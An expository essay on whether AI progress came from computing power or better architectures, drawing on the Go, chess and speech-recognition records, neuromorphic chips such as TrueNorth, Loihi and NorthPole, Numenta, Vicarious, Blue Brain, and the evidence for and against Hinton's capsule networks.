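DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. One network, trained on human games and then on games against itself, suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Its network guided the search, and the team trained the network to predict the search's chosen moves and the winner of each game, so the network and the search improved each other. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 of Google's AI chips where the older version had used 48.

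In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind also measured how much the network's architecture contributed. AlphaGo Zero replaced the earlier AlphaGo's two plain convolutional networks with a single residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers and make much deeper networks trainable. The team trained all four combinations of plain or residual design and separate or merged networks on the same self-play games, then tested each with the same search and five seconds per move. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

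A player 1,200 points behind can expect to score about one point in a thousand games. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a gain of 1,200 points would take about 75,000 times as much compute. This conversion is very loose, because the ratings come from games between closely related programs and the residual network was also deeper than the plain one. Still, architecture clearly mattered a great deal within a method that already used enormous compute. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

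Hand-built knowledge of Go also remained useful. In 2019 David Wu's program KataGo surpassed a leading open copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the compute. Most of the reduction in compute came from general improvements to the training method and the network, but features specific to Go helped further.

### Hardware and software in the game results

Grace and Thompson and colleagues both tried to measure how much of this progress came from computing power.

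| | Grace | Thompson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | 37.6 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019 |
| Progress in Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s |
| Role of computing power in chess | About half of the progress | 242 points per tenfold increase; 88% of the variation in ratings |
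| Role of computing power in Go | About half of the progress | 246 points per tenfold increase; 49% of the variation in ratings |

Computing power and algorithms improved over the same years, so a regression of chess ratings on computing power attributes some of the gains from algorithms to computing power. The 88% for chess therefore does not mean that software contributed only 12% of the progress. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the algorithms needed to use the extra power. For chess, they also measured computing power in positions examined per second, which rises when a programmer writes faster code for the same machine.

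Grace's method comes closer to separating the effects of hardware and software. She estimated the effect of hardware from programs running at different speeds and subtracted it from the total. She also found direct evidence of software progress, such as a program that was about 200 points stronger than its 2006 version on equivalent hardware. But her data are noisy, so "about half" is a reasonable summary, not a precise measurement. For example, one Swedish rating list moved to faster machines at the same time as a much stronger program took the lead, and both changes raised the ratings.

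Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment showing that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power. This shows the importance of software and gives some support to McCarthy's claim that human-level chess could take far less computation. It doesn't show that large computers were unnecessary. As *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out, some of the knowledge in modern engines came from running large computers. Counting only the compute used in play leaves out that earlier computation, and AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute in training.

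### Speech recognition

In 1971 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University produced two systems that can be compared because they had the same vocabulary.

Hearsay-II divided speech recognition among separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. Each module wrote its hypotheses to a shared "blackboard", where other modules could support or revise them. HARPY compiled its grammar and pronunciations in advance into a single network of about 15,000 states. Each path through the network was one way of saying a permitted sentence. As HARPY worked through a recording, it kept only the most promising paths, a method called beam search.

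Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme reported that HARPY understood 95% of the test sentences. Hearsay-II understood 91% with a restricted grammar and 74% with a broader one. HARPY also needed about a third as much computation, roughly 28 million instructions per second of speech compared with Hearsay-II's 85 million.

This does not fit Sutton's account well. He describes the winners as statistical methods that did much more computation, but HARPY did less computation than its rival, and people had written its grammar and pronunciation rules. It also left out the transition probabilities used in Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system that was a true statistical model but was slow because it examined every path. HARPY won because one general search procedure could use all its knowledge together.

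The history after 1976 supports Sutton better. Leonard Baum and colleagues had developed the hidden Markov model in the 1960s. James Baker, who had built Dragon, and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM pioneered its use in speech recognition. The model treats an utterance as a sequence of unseen states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities. A computer can estimate those probabilities from recordings, so more data and compute improve the system without anyone writing more rules. In the late 1980s Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx was tested on a 997-word vocabulary with speakers it had not heard before. It recognised 96% of words when it used statistics about which words follow which, and 71% when it had no limits on word order.

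Then progress slowed. Grace cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who wrote in 2012 that error rates in conversational speech seemed to be approaching a floor of 20–50%. That apparent floor was a limit of one design, and the better architecture that removed it was already known. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft had used a deep neural network in place of the part of a hidden Markov system that matches sounds to states. The error rate on telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same training recordings. Five years later, Microsoft reported 5.9% on a similar test.

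### What these cases support

Botvinnik's prediction failed, and so did the hope that hand-written rules for Go would lead to expert play. General search and learning methods replaced both approaches, and they improved as computers did. By the scoring used here, alpha-beta pruning, Monte Carlo tree search and deep networks made scaling more productive, but scaling was still necessary.

Chess and Go are unusually favourable cases for Sutton's argument. Their rules are exact and every game has a clear result, so a program can generate as much training data as its owners can pay for. Speech researchers had to collect and transcribe recordings, and they took decades longer to give up hand-written pronunciation dictionaries.

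## Neuromorphic chips and models of the neocortex

The networks in AlphaGo owed a little to neuroscience but ran on ordinary digital chips. Some researchers wanted to copy the brain much more closely. Chip designers built neuromorphic processors, whose circuits exchange pulses as nerve cells do, and promised that these would use far less energy. Others tried to work out the algorithm of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles perception, language and planning, and promised machines that would learn as people do. Publicity often merged the two promises. They should be judged separately, because a chip can save energy without making any program more intelligent, and a program based on a theory of the cortex can run on an ordinary computer.

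### Mead's energy argument

Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, set out the argument about energy in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). A typical microprocessor then did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, so each operation used about 10^−7 joules. Mead estimated that the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, perform about 10^16 operations a second on a few watts, or about 10^−16 joules per operation, which made the brain a billion times more efficient. He expected smaller transistors to make chips another 100 times more efficient before they reached physical limits, but a digital machine with the brain's capacity would still need 10 megawatts.

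Mead traced the waste to two causes. Chips used about 100 times as much energy to charge the wires between transistors as to switch the transistors themselves, and they switched about 10,000 transistors for each operation. Engineers could recover the factor of 100 by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. To recover the factor of 10,000, they would have to use the physics of the device for arithmetic. For example, currents that meet in a wire add up without an adding circuit.

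So far this is a claim about efficiency, measured in energy rather than compute. But Mead also noted that computers could not match even an insect's brain, and concluded that engineers could learn from the brain about "a new and much more effective form of computation". The energy figures don't support that conclusion, because two machines can compute the same function while using very different amounts of energy.

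Mead's forecast for digital chips has held up only in part. *Our Technology*, a page by a Stanford University group that builds neuromorphic chips, says he correctly predicted that today's computers would use ten million times as much energy per instruction as the brain uses per synaptic event. That is roughly right for a general-purpose processor. But most neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's 2022 H100 GPU performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation uses less than 10^−12 joules, over a thousand times less than the limit Mead foresaw. His figure for the brain is also uncertain. The commonly cited figures of 20 watts and 10^14 synapses imply that each synaptic event uses 200 times as much energy as he supposed.

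### Spikes, events and local memory

In most artificial neural networks, each neuron passes on a number, which the chip multiplies by a weight. A spiking neuron sends only identical brief pulses. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, give the rule for the neurons on one IBM chip, which update about 1,000 times a second:

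V(t+1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t) · wᵢ + L

V is the neuron's stored voltage, xᵢ is 1 if input i has just sent a spike and 0 if not, wᵢ is the weight of that input, and L is a constant leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 3, the leak is −1 and an input has a weight of 3. One spike raises V from 0 to 2. A second spike on the next tick takes it to 4, so the neuron fires. Without the second spike, V would have fallen to 1.

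This design should save energy in three ways. Since every input is 0 or 1, the chip adds weights and never multiplies, as the University of Utah's *Spiking Networks Architecture* lecture points out. The computation is also event-driven, so the chip does almost no work without spikes. If 5% of the neurons fire at a given moment, it does about a twentieth of the additions it would do if they all fired. Finally, each core keeps its weights in its own memory. In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), Mead estimates that sending a signal off a chip takes at least a thousand times as much energy as keeping it on the chip.

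The savings shrink when spikes have to carry precise numbers. If a network represents a value by counting spikes, a method called rate coding, it needs up to 100 spikes to distinguish 100 levels. Local memory doesn't have this drawback, but it also helps neural networks that don't use spikes.

### TrueNorth

People made both kinds of promise about IBM's programme, which Dharmendra Modha led and DARPA funded. In 2011, its first chips had 256 neurons each and could play Pong or navigate a simple maze. Scientific American's *A Chip that Thinks Like a Brain* said that year that neural computers would excel at "all the tasks that make regular machines choke". Modha was more careful when he wrote about the next chip, and said his team had not built a brain.

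That chip, TrueNorth, came out in 2014. It had 4,096 cores, a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks and was then head of AI research at Facebook, called it "very limited in many ways" in John Markoff's New York Times article *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (2014). He doubted that IBM's approach would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors, and thought that IBM's demonstration, spotting pedestrians and cars in video, was an inadequate test.

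Two years later Esser and colleagues, who worked in Modha's group, ran convolutional networks on TrueNorth. Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. That is difficult when neurons either fire or don't, because their output has no useful slope, so the team substituted an artificial slope near the firing threshold. They trained the networks on GPUs, keeping a precise copy of every weight and rounding it to −1, 0 or 1 for use on the chip.

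On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, a single TrueNorth chip classified 83.4% of the test images correctly. It processed 1,249 images a second on 204 milliwatts. A network spread over eight chips reached 89.3%, but only in simulation. The best conventional network scored 91.7%, also without the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. At detecting whether a recording contained speech, the larger TrueNorth network scored 97%, compared with 95% for the best earlier result. Esser and colleagues gave no energy figures for the rival networks, so their paper does not show how much energy TrueNorth saved.

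Larger systems were much less efficient. According to the review *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), boards with several TrueNorth chips classified 360 to 1,420 such images per joule, compared with more than 6,000 in the single-chip tests.

These results partly answered LeCun's doubts about accuracy, but the team got them by making TrueNorth behave like the networks LeCun had developed. Each neuron cleared its voltage after every image, so a spike served as a one-bit number and its timing carried no information. Esser and colleagues had also tried counting spikes, but single bits gave better accuracy for the energy used.

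### Loihi and Hala Point

Intel's Loihi chip, announced in 2017, copied more of the brain's biology. Its neurons can use the timing of spikes, and its synapses can change while the chip is running. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues at Applied Brain Research tested it on recognising a spoken keyword. Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per decision, compared with 1.5 for Intel's low-power Movidius chip and about 30 for a GPU, with roughly equal accuracy. The chips handled one recording at a time, which suits Loihi, while GPUs become much more efficient when they process many inputs together.

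In 2021 Mike Davies, who led Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, and his colleagues surveyed the results from Loihi. They found that conventional deep networks, in which signals flow in one direction from input to output, gained little or nothing from the chip. Networks with feedback loops, sparse activity or precisely timed spikes did some computations with orders of magnitude less time and energy than conventional methods. Intel's *Intro and New Tools* (2022) lists graph search, similarity search and LASSO regression, a statistical method that explains data with as few variables as possible, as examples.

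Graph search shows why some problems suit spikes. To find the shortest route across a map, a programmer can make each junction a neuron and give each road a delay proportional to its length. A spike at the starting point spreads along every road at once, and the first spike to reach the destination has taken the shortest route.

Intel's *Latest DNN Results on Loihi* (2021) reports that Loihi often used less energy than competing hardware but was slower on large rate-coded networks, which represent values as spike counts. Deep networks were difficult partly because of this coding. Errors built up from layer to layer, so deeper networks had to run longer to average them out, and the extra spikes congested the links between cores and chips. Small demonstrations were therefore a poor guide to the performance of large systems, and most of the demand for computing came from large neural networks.

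In 2024 Intel built Hala Point, a machine with 1.15 billion neurons, from 1,152 of its second-generation Loihi 2 chips. In an announcement carried by Fierce Network, Intel said that the computing cost of AI was rising unsustainably and that the industry needed "fundamentally new approaches capable of scaling". It also reported more than 15 trillion operations a second per watt. Intel measured this on an artificial network fed with random noise, so the figure describes the speed of the arithmetic and is little guide to performance on useful work. Sandia National Laboratories took the machine for research. Intel wants Loihi 2 to be an architecture for "the full breadth of intelligent information processing", but the published results concern speed and energy on particular tasks.

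### NorthPole drops the spikes

IBM's next chip, NorthPole, kept TrueNorth's local memory, with each of its 256 cores having its own, but dropped the spikes. It does ordinary neural-network arithmetic with 8-bit, 4-bit or 2-bit whole numbers. Modha has said that "Architecture trumps Moore's Law". He told the journal PNAS in 2025 that his team was driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture.

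Good evidence supports a version of that remark. In 2023 Modha's team reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many photographs per joule as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process, when both ran the standard network ResNet-50. Matching the manufacturing process makes this a fairer test than most in the field. However, it compares chip designs, and the neural network was conventional.

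Two years later, IBM used NorthPole to run language models. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 cards that draws 30 kilowatts. It runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter transformer, each serving 28 users, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. At full load, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens a second and uses about one joule per token.

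Modha claims on his *About Me* page that NorthPole is 70 times as energy-efficient as leading GPUs at the same latency, meaning the same delay for each user. GPUs save energy by handling many requests at once, which makes everyone wait a little longer, so a service that can tolerate the delay would gain less from NorthPole. Each chip also has only 224 megabytes of memory, so one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model needs 84 cards and a 120-billion-parameter model needs 440. DeBole and colleagues recommend the system for small and medium-sized models and call it a research prototype.

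Makers of mainstream AI chips also reduced the movement of data. Google's tensor processing unit, in use in its data centres by 2015, passes numbers between neighbouring multipliers instead of fetching them from memory each time. Mead cites Google's claim that the chip performs 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as ordinary processors and GPUs of the same generation. This design, called a systolic array, comes from work by H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson in the late 1970s and did not draw on neuroscience. Mead was right about the energy used in moving data, but Google used the more efficient chips to run more conventional AI.

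### Language models on Loihi 2 and new analogue chips

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Loihi 2. The model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a constant, so the chip can replace most multiplications with additions. The model also keeps a memory that it updates with each token, whereas a transformer refers back to all the earlier tokens. They estimated that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens a second, using 405 millijoules per token. Two transformers of similar size on an Nvidia Jetson, a small GPU for robots and cameras, generated 13 to 15 tokens a second and used at least 719 millijoules per token.

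The team had run only one block of the model on a single chip and extrapolated the rest. The chips being compared also ran different models. Averaged over six language tests, on which guessing would score about 33%, the Loihi model scored 39.6% and Qwen2, a 500-million-parameter transformer, scored 51.1%. Most of that gap probably comes from Qwen's better training, since a transformer with the same training as the Loihi model scored only 41.1%. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, the Loihi model used about a quarter as much energy per token on an H100 as on Loihi 2. The neuromorphic chip's advantage was in producing text for one user at a time.

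| Task | Brain-inspired chip | Rival | Accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (2016) | TrueNorth, one chip | Best conventional network | 83.4% against 91.7% | 0.16 mJ per image; no figure for the rival |
| Spoken keyword (2018) | Loihi | Movidius | About equal | 0.27 mJ against 1.5 mJ |
| Photographs (2023) | NorthPole | GPU of similar manufacture | Same network on both | About 1/25 of the GPU's |
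| Generating text (2025) | Loihi 2, estimated | Qwen2 on a Jetson | 39.6% against 51.1% | 405 mJ against at least 785 mJ per token |

Investors have put large sums into Mead's other proposal, using the physics of circuits to do arithmetic. EnCharge AI, which computes with analogue circuits inside memory, raised more than $100 million in February 2025. Mythic, another analogue company, ran out of money in 2022 but raised $125 million in December 2025. That month Unconventional AI, founded by the chip and software entrepreneur Naveen Rao, announced a first round of $475 million. It aims to match the energy efficiency of biology.

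Mead calculated in 2022 that an analogue chip might run a trained network on a ten-thousandth of the power a digital one needs. He also warned that analogue signals pick up noise at every step, that no two transistors are quite alike, and that chipmakers have spent decades optimising their factories for digital circuits. Engineers had tried the idea only at small scale. If the new companies succeed, their customers will probably use the savings to run more AI, as Google did.

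Modha, who founded IBM's programme, says it has received more than $225 million in US defence funding since 2008. He left IBM in July 2026 and started a company the next month, but has not said what it will make.

### Numenta and hierarchical temporal memory

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, argued in a 2004 book that the whole neocortex uses one general procedure to store sequences and predict what comes next. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to turn the theory into software.

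The company called its method hierarchical temporal memory. In a typical version, about 2,000 columns of simulated cells receive the input, and about 2% of the columns are active at once. Each column contains many cells that respond to the same input in different contexts. If the program has learned the sequences A-B-C and X-B-Y, B activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them, depending on whether A or X came before. Those cells then prime the cells for C or Y. If none of an active column's cells were primed, they all fire, which marks the input as unexpected. The program learns by strengthening the connections that led to correct predictions, without using backpropagation.

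In a 2016 comparison by Numenta's own researchers, the method forecast demand for New York taxis about as accurately as an LSTM and adapted faster when the researchers changed the pattern. This is a respectable result on a small problem. According to the 2015 essay *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry*, LeCun complained in a talk that year that neither Numenta's approach nor TrueNorth had beaten any of the field's standard benchmarks.

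In 2017 Hawkins argued in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that machines would not become intelligent without three features of the brain: learning by growing new connections, sparse activity, and a body that moves and senses. Large language models have since learned to do a wide range of intellectual work by adjusting the strengths of a fixed set of connections, and without a body. Some of them activate only part of the network for each token, which is a kind of sparsity, though engineers adopted it to save compute. Hawkins can reply that these systems are still not intelligent in his sense, but that makes his prediction hard to test.

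Numenta first sold software for detecting anomalies in data, such as signs of a failing server. By 2023 it was selling a product that ran transformers faster on ordinary processors. Hawkins's later theory of the cortex became the basis of the Thousand Brains Project, which split from the company and became a non-profit in 2025.

### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA result

Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. In 2017, he and his colleagues published Vicarious's recursive cortical network in *Science*. The network produced the best experimental result of any of these cortex-based systems.

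The network represents a letter's outline separately from its surface. It builds the outline from small pieces of contour, each of which can shift a little, and links between neighbouring pieces keep the line continuous. To read an image, it searches for the set of letters that together best explain the visible contours. This lets it separate overlapping letters, which make CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, hard for programs to read.

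After training on five clean examples of each character, Vicarious's network solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles. Security researchers consider such a test broken if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. A conventional deep network reached 89.9%, but it needed more than two million training images, and its score fell to 38.4% when the spacing between letters increased by 15%. On text in photographs, Vicarious's network slightly outperformed a leading deep-learning system that used about 300 times as much training data.

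This was evidence that a better-designed model could replace a lot of data. But much of the advantage came from assumptions about contours, which suit letters especially well, and Vicarious did not show the same gain on general photographs or language. With enough data, the conventional network also solved more of the original puzzles. In 2017 there was good evidence for a claim about efficiency in reading text, but not for one about general intelligence.

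Vicarious had raised money from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk on the promise of human-like AI. It later turned to software for industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet bought it for about $100 million, less than its investors had put in. Most of the company joined Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics business, while George and other researchers joined DeepMind.

### Markram's simulated brain

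Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to reproduce the brain in biological detail. He started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 talk, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. A later model of rat cortex had 4.2 million neurons. The ten years ended in 2019 without a simulation close to a human brain, so the forecast clearly failed.

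Markram expected to need a supercomputer capable of about 10^18 operations a second, so his forecast never claimed that a better architecture could substitute for computing power. The first public machine that fast appeared in 2022. Faster hardware would not have kept the project on schedule, because nobody had measured how most of the brain's cells connect or how those connections change as it learns. The team also had no way to check that a detailed simulation would think.

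The European Union had meanwhile chosen the Human Brain Project, which Markram led, for ten years of funding from 2013. In 2014 several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims, and Markram lost control of the project after a mediator's report. It moved towards shared data, software and research computers, including two neuromorphic machines, and ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and Markram's Open Brain Institute now offers Blue Brain's models to other researchers.

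### The proponents' reply

Supporters of brain-inspired computing reply that it never had a fair trial, because its software and training methods received so little work. Davies told VentureBeat (*Intel showcases neuromorphic computing innovations at Labs Day*) that the lack of a programming model was a major obstacle to selling neuromorphic chips. Sara Hooker makes a similar argument, which she calls the "hardware lottery", that ideas can fail because they do not suit the available machines. For example, a researcher who trains a spiking network on a GPU has to simulate every time step and gets none of the energy savings of a neuromorphic chip.

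*Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* also argues that LeCun was in a poor position to dismiss other designs for failing to win benchmarks, because he had worked on convolutional networks for two decades while they failed to win them. This is a good reason not to write off an idea early. But convolutional networks were already reading bank cheques in the 1990s, and they improved with more compute. The designers of one such network, AlexNet, reported in 2012 that all their experiments suggested it would improve with faster GPUs and larger datasets. Numenta and Vicarious had no comparable evidence that their methods would keep improving.

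The complaint about effort also fits some of these projects better than others. Spending on neuromorphic software has been tiny next to spending on GPUs, though the tools improved once researchers learned to train spiking networks with approximate gradients, as Esser and colleagues did. The complaint is weaker for IBM's group, which had two decades, steady government money and its own chips. Its engineers left spikes out of NorthPole even though they knew spiking hardware as well as anyone.

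## Capsule networks

Capsule networks are image-recognition neural networks that represent an object's parts and how they fit together. Geoffrey Hinton proposed them as a replacement for convolutional networks, which he had helped make dominant through his work on AlexNet. Like Hawkins and George, he took ideas from the brain's visual system. He also had Google's resources, and by 2017 he had a working version, which other researchers then tested closely.

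### Hinton's objection to pooling

Each filter in a convolutional network responds to a feature such as an edge. Many of these networks then apply max-pooling, which divides a filter's output into small regions and keeps only the highest value in each. Pooling reduces computation and makes the network tolerant of small shifts, but it discards the exact position of each feature. In a 2014 question-and-answer session, Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster", according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). He did not think a better design would make computing power unnecessary. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) reports that he declined to choose when asked in the same session whether big new ideas or computing power mattered more.

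Hinton's alternative was to track pose, meaning an object's position, size and orientation. He explained in *How to force unsupervised neural networks to discover the right representation* that each part's pose predicts the pose of the whole, and if the predictions agree, the whole is present. When the camera moves, the poses of a nose and a face both change, but the relation between them stays the same. A network that has learned this relation from a few angles should therefore recognise the face from other angles.

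*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) made the argument about data more precise. Convolution handles shifts automatically, but a flat image can also rotate, stretch in two directions and slant. A convolutional network has to copy its filters for each combination of these changes or see enough examples of each, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. For example, ten settings for each of these four changes give 10,000 combinations. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton suggested that this inefficiency might lead to the demise of convolutional networks.

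"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" (2017) gave no date for when capsules would overtake established methods. It compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century, and said capsules would probably need many more small insights before they could beat a mature technology. Recurrent networks took over commercial speech recognition about 15 years later, in the mid-2010s. On a similar timeline, capsules would succeed by about 2030.

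### How routing by agreement works

A capsule is a group of neurons that together output a vector, or list of numbers. In the 2017 version, the vector's length represents the probability that a certain part or object is present, and its direction represents the pose and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. The network decides which parts belong to which wholes by a procedure called routing by agreement:

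1. Each part's capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix for each possible whole. The result is a prediction of the whole's vector.
2. Each part starts by dividing its output equally among the possible wholes.
3. The capsule for each whole adds up the predictions, weighted by these shares. A "squashing" function then turns a total of length L into one of length L²/(1 + L²), which is always below 1.
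4. The network measures how well each prediction matches the whole's vector by taking their dot product, which is large when both are long and point the same way. It adds the result to a running score and gives each part's higher-scoring wholes a larger share.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, usually for three rounds in all.

Suppose a network has found two pen strokes that could form a 4 or a 7. Both strokes predict the pose vector (2, 0) for the 4, but for the 7 one predicts (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). In the first round, each stroke's weight is split evenly between the two digits. The weighted total for the 4 is (2, 0), which the squashing function shortens to (0.8, 0), and the total for the 7 is (1, 1), which becomes (0.47, 0.47). The dot product of each stroke's prediction with the shortened total is 1.6 for the 4 and 0.94 for the 7, so each stroke's share for the 4 rises from 50% to e^1.6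 ÷ (e^1.6 + e^0.94), or 66%.

| Round | Share each stroke gives the 4 | Length of the 4's vector | Length of the 7's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.92 | 0.16 |

After three rounds of routing, the network classifies the image as a 4 with fairly high confidence. In a lecture abstract, Hinton called this kind of routing a much better way than max-pooling to send each part of the image to the neurons that can process it.

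### Results on small images

The table gives the main results from 2017 and 2018. CIFAR-10 is the set of small colour pictures that IBM's group also used, and smallNORB contains photographs of toys taken from many angles.

| Test | Capsule network | Convolutional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single handwritten digits | 0.25% error, 8.2 million parameters | 0.39% error, 35.4 million parameters |
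| MultiMNIST, pairs of overlapping digits | 5.2% error, 11.4 million | 8.1% error, 24.6 million |
| affNIST, distorted digits | 21% error | 34% error |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% error, seven networks combined | None trained for comparison |
| smallNORB (2018) | 1.8% error, 310,000 | 5.2% error, 4.2 million |

On MNIST, the capsule network misclassified 25 of 10,000 test images, compared with 39 for the baseline. Part of this improvement came from an extra training task, in which the network had to redraw the digit from the capsule's vector. Without this task, three rounds of routing did no better than one. The capsule network had a quarter as many parameters as the baseline but needed about as much computation, because Sabour and colleagues had designed the baseline to match it.

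Routing helped more with overlapping digits, where three rounds reduced the error from 7.5% to 5.2%. The affNIST test was the closest to Hinton's prediction. The team trained both networks on digits in different positions until each reached about 99.2% accuracy, then tested them on rotated, stretched and slanted digits.

The capsule network's 10.6% error on CIFAR-10 was a warning sign. Convolutional networks had achieved about the same when researchers first tried them on the dataset, and by 2017 the best ones were at about 3%. Sabour and colleagues explained that a capsule network tries to account for everything in an image, and that the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 were too varied for a network of reasonable size to model.

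In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) replaced the vector with a 4 × 4 matrix for the pose and a separate number for the probability that the object is present. Their routing looks for tight clusters of predictions. With several crops of each test image, the error on smallNORB was 1.4%, compared with 2.56% for the best earlier result. A capsule network with only 68,000 parameters also beat the earlier record.

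They then trained networks on toys seen from a third of the horizontal angles and tested them on the rest. They stopped training the capsule network when its error rate on familiar angles matched the baseline's 3.7%. On new angles, the capsule network's error rate was 13.5% and the baseline's was 20%. This was good evidence for Hinton's prediction in a controlled setting, though the capsule network's error rate on new angles was still more than three times its rate on familiar ones.

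All these gains were on small, simple images. The smallNORB networks worked on crops of 32 × 32 pixels, while networks for ImageNet, a set of over a million varied photographs, commonly use 224 × 224, which is 49 times as many pixels. Hinton and colleagues planned to test much larger capsule networks on ImageNet. Others had trouble matching the smallNORB result. The code repository *matrix capsules with em routing* lists several attempts, the best of which reached 95.4% accuracy, against 97.8% for Hinton's version.

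### Did routing help?

The 2017 and 2018 comparisons used networks that differed in many ways, so they couldn't show which component had helped. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested routing separately. They compared each of five routing methods, including both of Hinton's, with two controls that kept the rest of the network the same. One control gave every connection the same strength, and the other set the strengths at random.

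On CIFAR-10, the 2017 routing method reached 88.9% accuracy with two rounds of routing and 86.5% with ten. Giving all connections between capsules equal strength reached 90.9%, and giving them random strengths reached 91.1%. Only one of the five routing methods tested beat both of these controls, and its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Equal strengths also did better than routing on digits rotated further than any in training, the sort of change routing should have helped with. When Paik and colleagues trained networks with routing and switched it off for testing, accuracy on smallNORB hardly changed and sometimes improved.

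Their networks began with a 34-layer convolutional network, which may have done most of the recognition before the capsules received any input. Their accuracy on smallNORB was also only about 91%, far below Hinton's. The study is therefore better evidence about adding routing to a conventional network than about the best pure capsule network.

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, re-examined the baseline from the 2017 tests. It had smaller filters than the capsule network and lacked global average pooling, a common final step that averages each filter's output over the whole image. They built a plain convolutional network with larger filters, global average pooling and 5.3 million parameters. It scored 94.1% on affNIST, compared with 66% for the original baseline and 79% for the capsule network, which had 13.5 million parameters in this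 test.

An ordinary network solved the distorted-digit problem with average pooling, a form of the operation Hinton had called a mistake. Averaging discards even more information about position than max-pooling does, but moving or tilting a digit doesn't change which digit it is. Removing routing from the capsule network also raised its score, to 81.8%.

Routing helped more with overlapping digits, where removing it from the capsule network reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 90.1%. But a convolutional network with larger filters and no global averaging reached 97.1%, compared with 95.2% for the best capsule result. Gu and colleagues found no single convolutional network that did best on every test, because averaging helped with distorted digits but hurt with overlapping ones. Even so, most of the 2017 evidence for capsules depended on a weak baseline.

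### Why deeper capsule networks failed

A network may need many levels of parts and wholes to recognise street scenes, though a small one can recognise digits without them. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether the 2017 design learns such a hierarchy. They trained 121 versions on affNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded which capsules were active and how they were connected.

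If the hierarchy were real, the network would assign the same part to different wholes in different images. In the middle layers of a typical five-layer network, each capsule could send its output to 16 capsules in the next layer, but in effect used fewer than two across the whole dataset, so the connections were almost fixed. The lengths of the vectors also changed when the team rotated or stretched an image, although only their directions should have changed.

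Many capsules also became "dead", with outputs close to zero for every image. In the fourth layer, 63% were dead, and in other networks the figure reached 84%. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to training. Each update to a capsule's matrices is proportional to its activity, and the signal that could increase its activity is proportional to the size of those matrices. Once the activity and the matrices are both close to zero, neither can recover. Adding layers produced more dead capsules, so a larger network wasted more of its parameters.

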